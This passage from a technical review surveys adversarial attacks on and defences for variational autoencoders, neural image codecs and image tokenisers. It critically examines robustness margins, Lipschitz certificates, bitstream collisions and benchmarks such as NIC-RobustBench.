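The encoder's noise and Jacobian affect the margin only through their relative size. If the encoder doubled every latent coordinate and the decoder halved it again, the noise and the Jacobian would both double and the margin would stay the same. The KL term limits this rescaling. An encoder that ignores its input also maximizes the margin, because its Jacobian is zero and no attack can move its latent vector, but such an encoder is useless. A margin therefore means little without a measure of reconstruction quality.

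To test the role of noise, Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. The measured margin for $r = 4$ grew with the constant, and under attack the models with more noise still gave the original image a high likelihood. They did not vary the Jacobian similarly because penalising it made the VAE a worse generator. The extra noise also spreads out the reconstructions, so the smallest $r$ for which a VAE is robust even without an attack grows with the constant. Once $p_0$ falls below 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$ is negative and there is no margin.

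The $\beta$-VAE multiplies the KL term of the loss by a constant $\beta$. Camuto and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ raised the encoder's noise, lowered its Jacobian norm and widened the margin. Kuzina and colleagues later got less favourable results when they attacked the encoder and scored the similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images, where 1 means identical. On MNIST the $\beta$-VAE scored 0.75 and the plain VAE 0.70, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the $\beta$-VAE scored 0.52 and the plain VAE 0.59. The $\beta$-VAE's reconstruction error on clean images was also higher than the plain VAE's, by 42% on MNIST and 25% on Fashion-MNIST.

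The measured margins also depend on the attack used to find them. Camuto and colleagues started from a radius of 10, ran an attack that maximises the change in the output, and reduced the radius until the attack failed. A weak attack fails at a larger radius than a strong one, so it overstates the margin. Their bound on the margin doesn't depend on an attack and also grows with the noise, which suggests that the measured growth is at least partly real.

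### Training the encoder to stay put

Cemgil and colleagues proposed smooth encoders in 2020. At each training step, they attack the encoder with projected gradient descent to find the perturbation, within a set size limit, that moves the latent distribution furthest. They then penalise the encoder for that movement, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

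Kuzina and colleagues quote results for these encoders on ColorMNIST, a set of MNIST digits in seven colours. A linear classifier predicts the digit from the latent vector, and the attacker tries to change the prediction while staying within an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Encoder | Accuracy, no attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Smooth encoder, trained with budget 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 2% |
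| Smooth encoder, trained with budget 0.2 | 95% | 92% | 87% |

Once the attack budget exceeded the one used in training, the attack succeeded almost everywhere and the 89% fell to 2%. The attack evidently had a usable gradient on this encoder, so a lost gradient is a less likely explanation for the 89%. The encoder trained with the larger budget needs the same check at a budget above 0.2.

The effect of smoothness on reconstruction quality is unknown. The quoted squared errors are 1,372 and 1,375, against 261 for the plain VAE Kuzina and colleagues trained. However, all six models they quote from Cemgil and colleagues have errors between 1,372 and 1,379, although their training differed considerably. This suggests that the gap comes from a different way of measuring error, or some other difference in the set-up, more than from smoothness. Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original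 papers and contacted the authors about it.

A cheaper way to flatten the model avoids running an attack during training. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, add a penalty on the gradient of the reconstruction loss:

$$\lambda_2 \,\big\lVert \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}\big(D(E(x)),\, x\big) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

To minimise this term, training has to differentiate a gradient, hence the name double backpropagation. Sun and colleagues aim to shrink the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder, but the penalty does this only indirectly. If $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is squared error, the gradient is

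$$2\,(J_D J_E - I)^\top (\hat{x} - x),$$

which is small whenever the reconstruction is good, however large the Jacobian is. An attacker may push in a direction that has nothing to do with the current reconstruction error. The penalty also acts only at the training images, so the model could still be steep a short distance away.

The penalty nevertheless worked fairly well in experiments. Sun and colleagues used the targeted attacks of Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues and the same area-under-the-curve measure. A larger area means more resistance, and blending the two pictures gives about 0.5. The table shows MNIST results before and after adding the penalty. Judging by the text of Sun and colleagues' paper, the column headings in its tables are swapped, so the values here follow the text.

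| Model trained by Sun and colleagues | Area, latent-space attack | Area, output-space attack | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.304 → 0.550 | 0.277 → 0.447 | 0.238 → 0.319 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 0.264 → 0.529 | 0.239 → 0.402 | 0.259 → 0.297 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 0.409 → 0.614 | 0.143 → 0.323 | 0.174 → 0.237 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.693 → 0.801 | 0.361 → 0.605 | 0.133 → 0.168 |

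On the protected VAE, the latent-space attack did worse than blending would, so its area of 0.55 partly reflects poor optimisation. The output-space attack is a fairer test, and its area of 0.447 is only slightly better for the attacker than blending. Sun and colleagues report that the altered images fooled the protected models only when they already looked like the target. The optimiser could therefore still reach the target, so the gradient had not vanished, but it may have missed a less visible alteration that would also have worked. Protection raised reconstruction loss by 15% to 36% on MNIST but changed it by no more than about 3% on CelebA, where the areas also grew.

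In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the latent vectors of each digit and used the resulting probabilities as a classifier. It was right on 95.3% of clean MNIST images. Projected gradient descent with the classifier's own gradient reduced this only to 93.6%, but images made with the gradient of LeNet, a small unrelated network, reduced it to 88.8%. If both attacks had the same budget, the classifier's own gradient was less effective than LeNet's, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking. The mixture may be responsible, because its normalised probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. On SVHN the two attacks were almost equally effective.

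### Correcting the latent vector after the attack

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE as it is and correct its latent vector at inference time. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The decoder and the prior together determine the true posterior,

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(x \mid z)\, p(z),$$

which is high for latent vectors that are plausible in themselves and decode to something like $x$. The encoder provides only a quick approximation of this distribution. When an attacker adds a faint pattern to a 7 and the encoder returns the latent vector of a 0, the picture still looks like a 7. Latent vectors that decode to a 7 still explain it much better than the one the encoder chose.

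The defence therefore starts from the encoder's output and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. Each step gives the latent vector a random momentum and then makes a series of small moves, steered by the gradient of $\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z)$. The new position is accepted or rejected at random, with a probability chosen to keep the samples faithful to the posterior. The gradient passes through the decoder, so the defender is running a decoder search of their own. The MNIST experiments used 500 steps of 20 moves each.

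A theorem in the paper bounds the distance between the corrected latent distribution and the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The bound is the sum of the sampler's remaining distance from the posterior, the encoder's error in approximating the clean image's posterior, and a remainder that shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size. The theorem applies only in the limit of very small perturbations, so it does not certify the model for any particular perturbation budget.

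The table gives results without and with the correction, for attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The attacker knew the encoder but not the defence. One attack targeted the encoder and the other a linear classifier on the latent vector.

| Dataset used by Kuzina and colleagues | Similarity of reconstructions under attack | Classifier accuracy, no attack | Classifier accuracy under attack | Squared reconstruction error, no attack |
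|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% | 579 → 478 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% | 814 → 764 |
| ColorMNIST (digits) | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% | 261 → 206 |

The correction improves the reconstruction of clean images on all three datasets, as expected, since it searches for latent vectors that decode to the input. However, the classifier performs worse on clean inputs with the correction, which contradicts Kuzina and colleagues' claim that it does not reduce performance on them. They trained the classifier on the encoder's means, and the sampler probably moves the latent vectors away from where the classifier learned its boundaries. The correction also slows inference. NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent variables, takes 0.43 seconds to process one face without the correction and 63 seconds with the 1,000 steps they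 used.

The correction should permanently remove one type of harmful input, pictures that the encoder maps to the wrong latent vector but the decoder still fits best with the right one. Two other types remain. The decoder may fit a picture best with the wrong latent vector, or the sampler may start too far from the right region to reach it in the available steps. To find such pictures, an attacker has to include the defence in the attack.

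Kuzina and colleagues also maximised the distance between the latent vectors after the correction, and found the attack much harder. The two reconstructions stayed about as similar as the two inputs. With a very large budget, the attack changed a 4 into something that a person would also read as a 0 or a 9. They attribute part of this apparent robustness to the sampler's randomness, since the sampler may take a different path after every update of the attack. Such randomness makes the gradient noisy without removing any harmful input, and attackers usually deal with it by averaging the gradient over many runs. The gradient may also vanish or explode over the sampler's 10,000 successive moves on MNIST.

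Ramanaik and colleagues put the defence through a stronger adaptive test. Their attack, GRILL, multiplies the change in the output by the summed changes in intermediate layers, so that some gradient survives when parts of the network pass on almost none. They added the Monte Carlo correction to five autoencoders and optimised a single perturbation for all images while the defence was running. Total distortion was lower than without the defence, so the correction did limit the damage. But GRILL caused much more distortion than the strongest ordinary attack on the same defended models:

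| Defended model | GRILL's largest lead over the strongest ordinary attack |
|---|---|
| NVAE | 102% |
| $\beta$-VAE | 78% |
| TC-VAE, which penalises dependence between latent coordinates | 35% |
| DiffAE, whose decoder is a diffusion model | 15% |
| MAE, a masked autoencoder with no latent noise | none |

On the defended NVAE, an evaluator with only the ordinary attack could thus have measured half the possible distortion. The $\beta$-VAE result is the most informative about the defence, because GRILL and the best ordinary attack were about equally strong on that model without the correction, and the gap of up to 78% opened only once the defence was in place. Part of the apparent protection must therefore have come from hindering the optimiser. However, the percentages compare the two attacks and do not measure how harmful the remaining distortion was. A separate perturbation for each image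 could also do at least as much damage as the shared one used in this test.

### Certificates

A better attack can always overturn a claim of robustness that rests on failed attacks. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof about the network's weights that holds for every perturbation up to a stated size, including those no optimiser can find.

Barrett and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to derive such a proof for VAEs in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*. A function is $M$-Lipschitz if its outputs are never more than $M$ times as far apart as its inputs. If the decoder is $a$-Lipschitz and the encoder's mean is $b$-Lipschitz, a perturbation $\delta$ can move the noise-free reconstruction by at most $ab\lVert\delta\rVert$.

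The noise complicates this, so the certificate gives a probability. Suppose that the encoder's standard deviations form a fixed vector $\sigma$, and that two reconstructions, one of the clean and one of the altered image, should differ by at most $r$ with a probability of at least $q$. One of the two bounds in the paper guarantees this for all perturbations with a Euclidean length up to

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\,\frac{r^2}{a^2} - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}.$$

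The other bound doesn't have such a simple form, and the larger of the two applies. Neither bound depends on the input, so a designer can choose the guarantee before training.

More noise shrinks this margin but enlarges the margin of Camuto and colleagues, because the two results assume different decoders. Camuto and colleagues allow a decoder whose output changes abruptly at a boundary, and noise blurs that boundary. Here the output cannot change abruptly, so noise only adds to the difference between the two reconstructions. In practice, the Lipschitz constants mattered far more than the noise.

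To enforce a constant $M$ on a network with $L$ layers, Barrett and colleagues limit each layer to $M^{1/L}$. They repeatedly adjust each weight matrix until its non-zero singular values are all 1, then multiply its output by $M^{1/L}$. Instead of rectifiers they use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts values within small groups of units and never switches a unit off. This construction incidentally helps the attacker's optimiser, because the layers of their encoder never widen and so the gradient of a latent-space attack is exactly $b$ times as long at the pixels as at the latent vector. The gradient can't vanish through saturation or near-zero singular values, so failed latent-space attacks on this model are better evidence of robustness than they would be on an ordinary VAE.

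The guarantee covers only small changes to the input. In one of their MNIST experiments, Barrett and colleagues used $r = 8$, $q = 0.5$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert = 0.1$. With these values, the formula gives a certified length of 0.22 for $a = b = 5$ and only 0.05 for $a = b = 10$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.22 corresponds to changing every pixel by about 2 of 255 steps. Yet $r = 8$ allows a root-mean-square change of 0.29 per pixel in the reconstruction, which is easily visible, and a probability of 0.5 permits a larger change in up to half of the draws.

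Smaller constants widen the certificate but damage the reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues found a useful range of about 5 to 10. Reconstructions were too poor below that range, and the model was about as easy to attack as a standard VAE above it. Within the range, models with wider margins reconstructed test images less well. The latent vectors also spread far beyond the prior, so random draws from the prior no longer resembled the vectors the decoder had learned to decode. A larger weight on the KL term reduced this problem.

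The measured margins of the Lipschitz VAE were always wider than the certified ones, and wider on average than those of a standard VAE. Barrett and colleagues measured them with the same kind of attack as Camuto and colleagues, and note that the estimate assumes a flawless optimiser. In the latent-space attack of Kos and colleagues on MNIST, perturbations averaged 2.96 in length, about 13 times the certified length of 0.22. For perturbations of that size, the evidence that a Lipschitz VAE is robust still comes from failed attacks rather than certification.

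## Neural image compression: different images, the same file

A neural image codec is an autoencoder that stores pictures in small files. Like the sender imagined by Kos and colleagues, it transmits a latent vector in place of a picture, but it first rounds the vector's numbers so that they take up few bits. Two slightly different latent vectors can therefore become the same file. Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) used this in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* to make pictures that look quite different compress to identical files, a result they call a bitstream collision.

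A collision could defeat a digital signature. A signing program may compress a picture, hash the compressed file and sign the hash. If another picture compresses to the same file, the signature is also valid for that picture. A forger can then swap the two pictures, or the signer can deny having signed the original.

Every lossy codec has collisions, in which different pictures compress to the same file, because there are far fewer small files than pictures. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels takes up 1,572,864 bits. If a codec reduces such pictures to 10,000 bits, an average of $2^{1,562,864}$ pictures share each file. With JPEG, the pictures that share a file normally look alike. Madden and colleagues found that neural codecs do not guarantee this.

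### From picture to file

The encoder $E$ turns the picture $x$ into a latent vector of real numbers, and the codec rounds each of them to the nearest integer. An entropy coder then writes the integers as bits without losing anything. It relies on a learned probability model and spends few bits on likely values. An integer with probability $p$ costs about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1024. The receiver recovers the integers from the file, and the decoder $D$ turns them into a picture. Training minimises

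$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(\hat z)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(x, D(\hat z))\big], \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{round}(E(x)),$$

where the first term is the file size and $d$ measures the distortion of the picture. A larger $\lambda$ gives better pictures and bigger files, so developers train a codec at several quality settings.

Rounding is a form of quantisation, so it blocks the gradient. Latent values of 3.2 and 3.3 both become 3, and the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if the model is vulnerable. Comparing two files bit by bit doesn't give an attack a useful signal either, because changing a single integer can alter many of the bits that follow it.

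Codec developers face the same obstacle in training. *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the substitutes for rounding that developers usually use, including adding uniform noise and the straight-through estimator. An attacker who wants to change the decoded picture can use the same substitutes, but an attacker who wants a collision doesn't need them.

### Leaving out the rounding

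Madden and colleagues skip the rounding and the entropy coder and match the continuous latent vectors:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert E(x') - E(x_t) \rVert.$$

This is an ordinary latent-space attack. It starts from a source image that looks nothing like the target $x_t$. After every step, the program compresses the current image properly and stops if the resulting file is identical to the target's.

The shortcut works because rounding absorbs small errors. If a coordinate of the target is 3.2, any value between 2.5 and 3.5 rounds to the same integer. Near a rounding threshold, however, even a small error can change the integer. If a coordinate is 3.499 in the target and 3.501 in the altered picture, the files differ even though the latent vectors are almost identical. Among 10,000 coordinates with evenly spread fractional parts, about 20 would lie within 0.001 of a threshold.

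Plain gradient descent on this objective largely failed. Either it stalled before the files matched, or it turned the source into the target, which makes the collision worthless. A linear approximation of the encoder explains the second outcome. For half the squared distance, each step moves the picture by a multiple of

$$J_E^\top J_E\,(x_t - x').$$

Every difference between the two pictures that affects the encoder's output therefore shrinks, and only differences that don't affect it remain. A codec is designed to discard what people hardly notice, so the result looks like the target. Madden and colleagues observed the same effect locally when editing one patch of the altered picture changed a patch of similar size in the decoded picture.

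Their remedy is to set most of the gradient to zero before each update, so that most pixels never change. The mask that worked best lets only every third row of pixels change, and those changes have to compensate for the two thirds of the picture that stay identical to the source.

Suppose an image has three pixels, one above the other, and the encoder records only their average. The source pixels are all 0.2 and the target pixels are all 0.4. Unmasked descent raises every pixel equally until all three are 0.4, which reproduces the target. If the mask lets only one pixel change, that pixel rises to 0.8 while the others stay at 0.2. The average is again 0.4, but the result is the dark source with a bright stripe. The mask therefore rules out the solution the attacker doesn't want, the target image itself, but doesn't make a collision easier to reach.

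The stripe may also need pixel values outside the valid range. With a target of 0.9, the free pixel would have to be 2.3, well above white. A real encoder records much more than an average, but the same problem occurs in the free rows wherever the source and target differ strongly.

### Success by model and quality setting

Madden and colleagues attacked three small codecs. Two use a factorised prior, a probability model that treats the latent values as independent, and differ only in their activation functions. The third uses a scale hyperprior, a second, smaller code stored in the same file that describes how widely the latent values vary in different parts of the picture. The test pictures came from CelebA, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from Kodak, a standard set of 24 photographs used in compression research. The attack ran for up to 5,000 steps on the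 factorised-prior models and 20,000 on the hyperprior model.

| Quality setting | Factorised prior, both versions (CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak) | Scale hyperprior (CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 19% / 5% / 33% |
| 2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 11% / 4% / 17% |
| 3 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 32% / 94% / 92% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

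Higher settings produce longer files, so fewer pictures share each file and the attacker has more information to match. The hyperprior adds integers that must also match. Both are plausible reasons for the falling success rates, but a rate of zero means only that this optimiser found no match in the steps it had. Users who stayed at the settings where the attack failed would also lose much of the benefit of a neural codec, because these codecs compress better than JPEG only below setting 5, according to Madden and colleagues.

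The perturbations were visible as noise, but the source was still recognisable. Across all attempts, successful or not, the altered images' average MS-SSIM (a structural similarity score where 1 means identical) was 0.71 to 0.75 with the source and 0.11 to 0.18 with the target.

The reported pixel distances also raise doubt about whether the colliding pictures were valid images. For one model, they differed from the target by a root mean square of 1.89 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the maximum is 1, or 1.73 if the squared differences are summed over the three colour channels. Either the pictures were on a different scale, or some pixels had values that no screen can display. An attacker who wants an ordinary image file must keep the values in range and round them to 8 bits, and the images must still collide afterwards.

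Two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner, produced no collisions. The comparison is uneven, because projected gradient descent could change each pixel by at most 0.1, while the masked attack could change the free pixels by any amount. When Madden and colleagues raised that limit until 5% of attempts succeeded, similarity to the source had dropped to 0.02. Running both attacks with and without the mask at the same limits would separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the limit.

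A failed projected gradient descent attack is weak evidence that a codec is robust. In *Control Your View*, Liang and colleagues tried to make codecs decode one 768 × 512 photograph as another, using an output-space attack with a budget of 0.08. A good codec nearly reproduces its input, so the gradient initially points straight from the source picture to the target. The attack uses up its budget adding a faint copy of the target, and then has to find one of the narrow regions where the codec amplifies small changes.

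They tracked the cosine similarity between the perturbation and this faint copy. With a step size of 0.005, the similarity reached 0.82 after 30 steps and was still 0.74 after 500, so the attack had made little progress. With a step size of 0.01, it fell to 0.21, but the steps were too large to settle on a good solution. Halving the step size after each fifth of the run made the attack work, which showed that the gradient had been available and that the step size alone had made these codecs look robust. With a budget of 0.1 and up to 40,000 steps, the decoded pictures came within a root-mean-square error of about 0.07 to 0.12 of the target, depending on the codec.

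### Numerical precision as an obstacle

Madden and colleagues got no collisions until they switched off TF32, a mode in which Nvidia's graphics processors multiply numbers at reduced precision. This led them to a defence that converts some of the codec's latent values or weights from single to half precision. Near 3, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.002 apart, compared with about 0.0000002 for single precision. The defence cut the attack's success rate to zero on all three models, on both CelebA and ImageNet, at quality setting 1.

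The experiment used the same attack with and without the defence, so it shows only that this attack no longer works. The files have not become longer, so many pictures still share each file. The experiment provides no evidence that the defence makes the colliding pictures look more alike, though it might.

Madden and colleagues also report that under TF32 the distance between the latent vectors became as small as before, and only the exact match failed. The gradient therefore still brought the attacker close to a match, which probably failed because a small number of coordinates were on the wrong side of a rounding threshold.

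An adaptive attacker has several ways to deal with them. The weights are known, so the attacker can compute gradients with a single-precision copy and use the half-precision codec only to check for a match. The objective can also change. Instead of the target's exact latent value of 3.499, the attacker can aim for 3, the middle of the interval, which leaves a margin of almost 0.5 against numerical error:

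$$\min_{x'} \sum_j \max\big(0,\; |E(x')_j - \hat z_{t,j}| - 0.5 + m\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the target's rounded latent vector and $m$ is the desired margin. The loss is zero once every coordinate is inside its interval by at least $m$. Only experiments can show whether the optimiser can reach that point, but a defence that relies on coordinates close to a threshold should at least be tested against an attack that avoids them.

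Collisions made on one factorised-prior model also held on the other in 96% to 97% of cases on CelebA and about 90% on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with such extreme sensitivity, because if a slight change in arithmetic breaks a collision, replacing the whole network should break nearly all of them. The two models also have identical success rates at setting 4 on all three datasets. They may be more closely related than their description suggests, and an independent replication would be useful. None of the collisions transferred between the factorised-prior models and the hyperprior model.

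The sensitivity would also be a nuisance for honest users. If two computers round intermediate results differently, they may compress the same picture to different files, and a valid signature would then fail verification. To prevent this, everyone who checks a signature would have to reproduce the signer's arithmetic exactly.

### When a sensitive encoder helps

A small Lipschitz constant protected the VAEs of Barrett and colleagues, because it limits how far a perturbation can move the latent vector. Madden and colleagues argue that collisions call for the opposite. If the encoder has the Lipschitz constant $L$, then

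$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \ge \frac{1}{L} \lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert.$$

The right-hand side is the smallest possible distance between two pictures whose latent vectors differ by a given amount. A larger $L$ lowers it, so colliding pictures can be closer together. For an encoder that multiplies a single pixel by $L$ and rounds the result, a large $L$ protects against collisions between very different pixel values. Two values can round to the same integer only if they differ by at most 0.1 when $L = 10$, or 0.01 when $L = 100$. But a large $L$ also lets a faint perturbation move the latent value across many rounding thresholds, so it is usually considered a weakness.

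For real encoders the argument is much weaker, because the inequality describes how close colliding pictures may be, not how far apart they can be. The Lipschitz constant measures the encoder's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, whereas collisions depend on its least sensitive directions. For example, an encoder that maps two pixels $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(100x_1,\, 0.01x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100, yet $x_2$ can go from black (0) to white (1) without changing the rounded result.

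Madden and colleagues therefore also define a contraction constant,

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert}{\lVert E(x) - E(y) \rVert},$$

and show that a small $C$ keeps colliding pictures close together. It is the more useful quantity, but it may not be finite. A continuous encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must give some different pictures exactly the same latent vector, and the bound then allows any distance.

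JPEG's central transform preserves distances, so both constants are 1. If two pictures share a JPEG file, their corresponding coefficients differ by at most one quantisation step, which limits how different the pictures can be. JPEG usually also averages away some fine colour detail before this transform. The limit is loose at very low quality, where the steps are large. Still, JPEG's structure explains why the attack fails completely on it, while the attack's failure on the neural codecs at setting 5 has no such explanation.

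### Bigger files and damaged pictures

Most attacks on neural codecs have easier goals than a collision. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the attacker's objective as distortion of the decoded picture, file size, or both.

An attack on file size pushes latents towards values that the probability model assigns low probability, so the entropy coder needs many bits for each. Training already requires a differentiable estimate of the file size, which the attacker can maximise. The gradient passes through the probability model and the encoder but not the decoder.

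Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, measured both kinds of damage on five codecs with 400 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 16/255. The attack on file size raised the average to an estimated 17.97 bits per pixel, not far below the 24 bits of an uncompressed picture. They estimated the size because encoding such pictures can take too long. The attack on the reconstruction reduced its quality to 9.90 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about a third of the range from black to white.

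Attacks that damage the decoded picture often enlarge the compressed file too. In *Control Your View*, Liang and colleagues altered photographs so that each would decode as a different photograph. The altered photographs took up 0.99 bits per pixel instead of 0.11 on one codec and 4.6 instead of 0.72 on another, and a third codec could not finish encoding them within five minutes. An attacker can therefore waste storage or processing time without trying to.

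### JPEG AI and NIC-RobustBench

JPEG AI is the first international standard for image codecs trained end to end. It has a base operation point and a more complex high operation point, which compresses better but runs more slowly. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024), Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues attacked versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 of JPEG AI and a range of other neural codecs. They used six attacks with several objectives, ran each with four sets of parameters, and added random noise for comparison.

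JPEG AI was fairly robust. Version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1, and the base operation point was more robust than the high one. Perturbations made for one version also affected others, so an attacker may not need the exact version the victim uses. As in *Control Your View*, the attacks made files larger even when they targeted only the picture.

JPEG AI's robustness in these tests may be partly due to how the gradient was computed. To simplify backpropagation, Kovalev and colleagues attacked only the core network, then tested the altered images on the full codec, which adds filters. An attacker who differentiated through the filters too might do more damage.

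Several of the same researchers later built a larger benchmark. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, combine 10 types of codec in 47 variants with eight attacks, six objectives and nine defences. They report two scores, where $q$ is a measure of the similarity of two pictures and $F$ is the whole codec:

$$\Delta = q(x, x') - q\big(F(x), F(x')\big), \qquad \delta = q\big(x, F(x)\big) - q\big(x', F(x')\big).$$

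A positive $\Delta$ means that compression made the clean and altered pictures less alike, so the codec amplified the perturbation. A positive $\delta$ means that the codec reproduced the altered picture less faithfully than the clean one. (Kovalev and colleagues write $\Delta$ for what we call $\delta$.) The table shows averages over all attacks that maximise the codec's error on the altered picture, where $q$ is VMAF, a perceptual score from 0 to 100.

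| Codec tested by Bychkov and colleagues | $\Delta$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Scale hyperprior | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Factorised prior | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high operation point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base operation point | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| HiFiC, trained against a discriminator | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC, with a diffusion model as decoder | 40.1 | 23.9 |

JPEG AI's two operation points rank in the opposite order here from the one Kovalev and colleagues found for earlier versions. The codecs for which Madden and colleagues produced collisions are among the most robust here. MBT-2018 did best in this table but was the most vulnerable codec when the attack targeted file size. A codec's robustness against one attack objective is evidently a poor predictor of its robustness against others.

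Bychkov and colleagues find that larger codecs tend to be more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and damage. They also conclude that within a family of codecs, the variants that compress most are the most robust. Their VMAF results for the factorised prior contradict this, since $\Delta$ falls from 5.9 at setting 1 to 2.7 at setting 6. On this measure, the low settings, where collisions are easiest, are also more easily damaged.

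Averages over attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, so the next table shows $\Delta$ for individual attacks on two codec variants. The similarity measure this time is SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures.

| Attack | QRes-VAE, variant 2048 | JPEG AI 7.1, high operation point, variant b05 |
|---|---|---|
| FTDA, designed for codecs | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| I-FGSM, steps along the gradient's sign | 0.60 | 0.05 |
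| MADC-$L_\infty$, which also limits visible change | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Projected gradient descent | −0.11 | 0.04 |

FTDA nearly destroys the picture on QRes-VAE, but an evaluator who tried only projected gradient descent would conclude that the model suppresses perturbations. Bychkov and colleagues suspect that some attacks lose accuracy because they use only the gradient's sign. That can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM also uses only the sign and does almost as much damage as FTDA. I-FGSM differs from projected gradient descent mainly in starting from the unaltered picture rather than a random point nearby. Results on QRes-VAE also varied widely between pictures.

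Rounding does not seem to mask the gradient in these tests. Two gradient-free attacks caused negligible damage with 10,000 queries per picture, so one common sign of masking is absent.

### Defences that check the decoded picture

Some of the benchmark's defences transform the picture before compression and reverse the transformation afterwards. Flipping the picture worked well, and Bychkov and colleagues say this is because the perturbation no longer works on the flipped picture. That explanation assumes the attacker ignores the flip. An attacker who knows about it can flip the picture, attack it as usual and flip the result back, so the defence should offer hardly any protection against such an attacker.

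The refinement proposed by Liang and colleagues was better tested. Before storing a picture, their codec takes one gradient step on the input to reduce the file size and the difference between the decoded picture and the picture it received. A codec can measure its error this way because its correct output is the picture it received, whereas a classifier does not have the true label. They attacked the defended codecs once by treating the refinement as the identity during backpropagation and once by differentiating through it exactly. At a budget of 16/255, reconstruction quality was 24.6 and 25.0 decibels respectively, compared with 9.9 without the defence. Files were still large, averaging 11.8 and 11.6 bits per pixel, although one codec went from 14.3 to just over 1.

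Anyone who has both a picture and its file can also detect a collision by decoding the file and comparing the result with the picture. A colliding picture shares the target's file, so it decodes to the same image as the target, and the mismatch is visible. Suppose a signature scheme accepts a picture only if it lies within a distance $r$ of its own reconstruction. Two accepted pictures with the same file have the same reconstruction, so they are at most $2r$ apart. This guarantee holds against any attack and needs only one run of the decoder, but it does not help a receiver who has only the file.

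## Image tokenisers with a finite codebook

An image tokeniser replaces each latent vector with an entry from a fixed list, the codebook, whereas a codec rounds each latent number separately. The picture becomes a sequence of entry numbers, or tokens, much as a text tokeniser turns a sentence into a sequence of word pieces.

The encoder first maps the picture to $T$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The codebook contains $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, called codes, which training usually fits together with the encoder and decoder. For each $h_i$ the quantiser picks the nearest code:

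$$q_i = \arg\min_{k} \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert.$$

The decoder receives only the chosen codes. TiTok represents a picture of 256 × 256 pixels with 128 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes of 64 numbers. Each token therefore takes 13 bits and the picture takes 1,664 bits, compared with about 1.57 million bits uncompressed. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each.

Multimodal models need tokens because a language model predicts the next item from a finite vocabulary. If pictures are also represented as tokens, one model can read and generate both text and pictures. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for the growing interest in token-based image generation in *CODA*. A model that reads tokens gets no other information about the picture, so a perturbation that corrupts the tokens can harm every model built on the same tokeniser.

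### An example with two codes

Suppose the codebook contains only $A = (0, 0)$ and $B = (2, 0)$, and the encoder outputs $h = (0.8, 0)$. The nearest code is $A$. The boundary between the two codes is the line where the first coordinate equals 1, so $h$ is 0.2 away from it.

A perturbation that moves $h$ by 0.1 to the right leaves the token at $A$ and the decoder's input unchanged, but one that moves it by 0.3 flips the token to $B$ and shifts the decoder's input by 2. As with rounding in a codec, plain backpropagation gives a zero gradient even though a small shift can change the picture.

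### Two substitutes for the missing gradient

One way round this is to attack $h$ before quantisation, as Madden and colleagues did with codecs, but the objective then ignores the codebook. In the example, moving $h$ up by 5 scores much higher than moving it right by 0.3, even though the upward move leaves the token at $A$.

The other way is the straight-through estimator, which developers also use to train tokenisers. Liu and colleagues write it as

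$$z = h + \mathrm{sg}[e_q - h],$$

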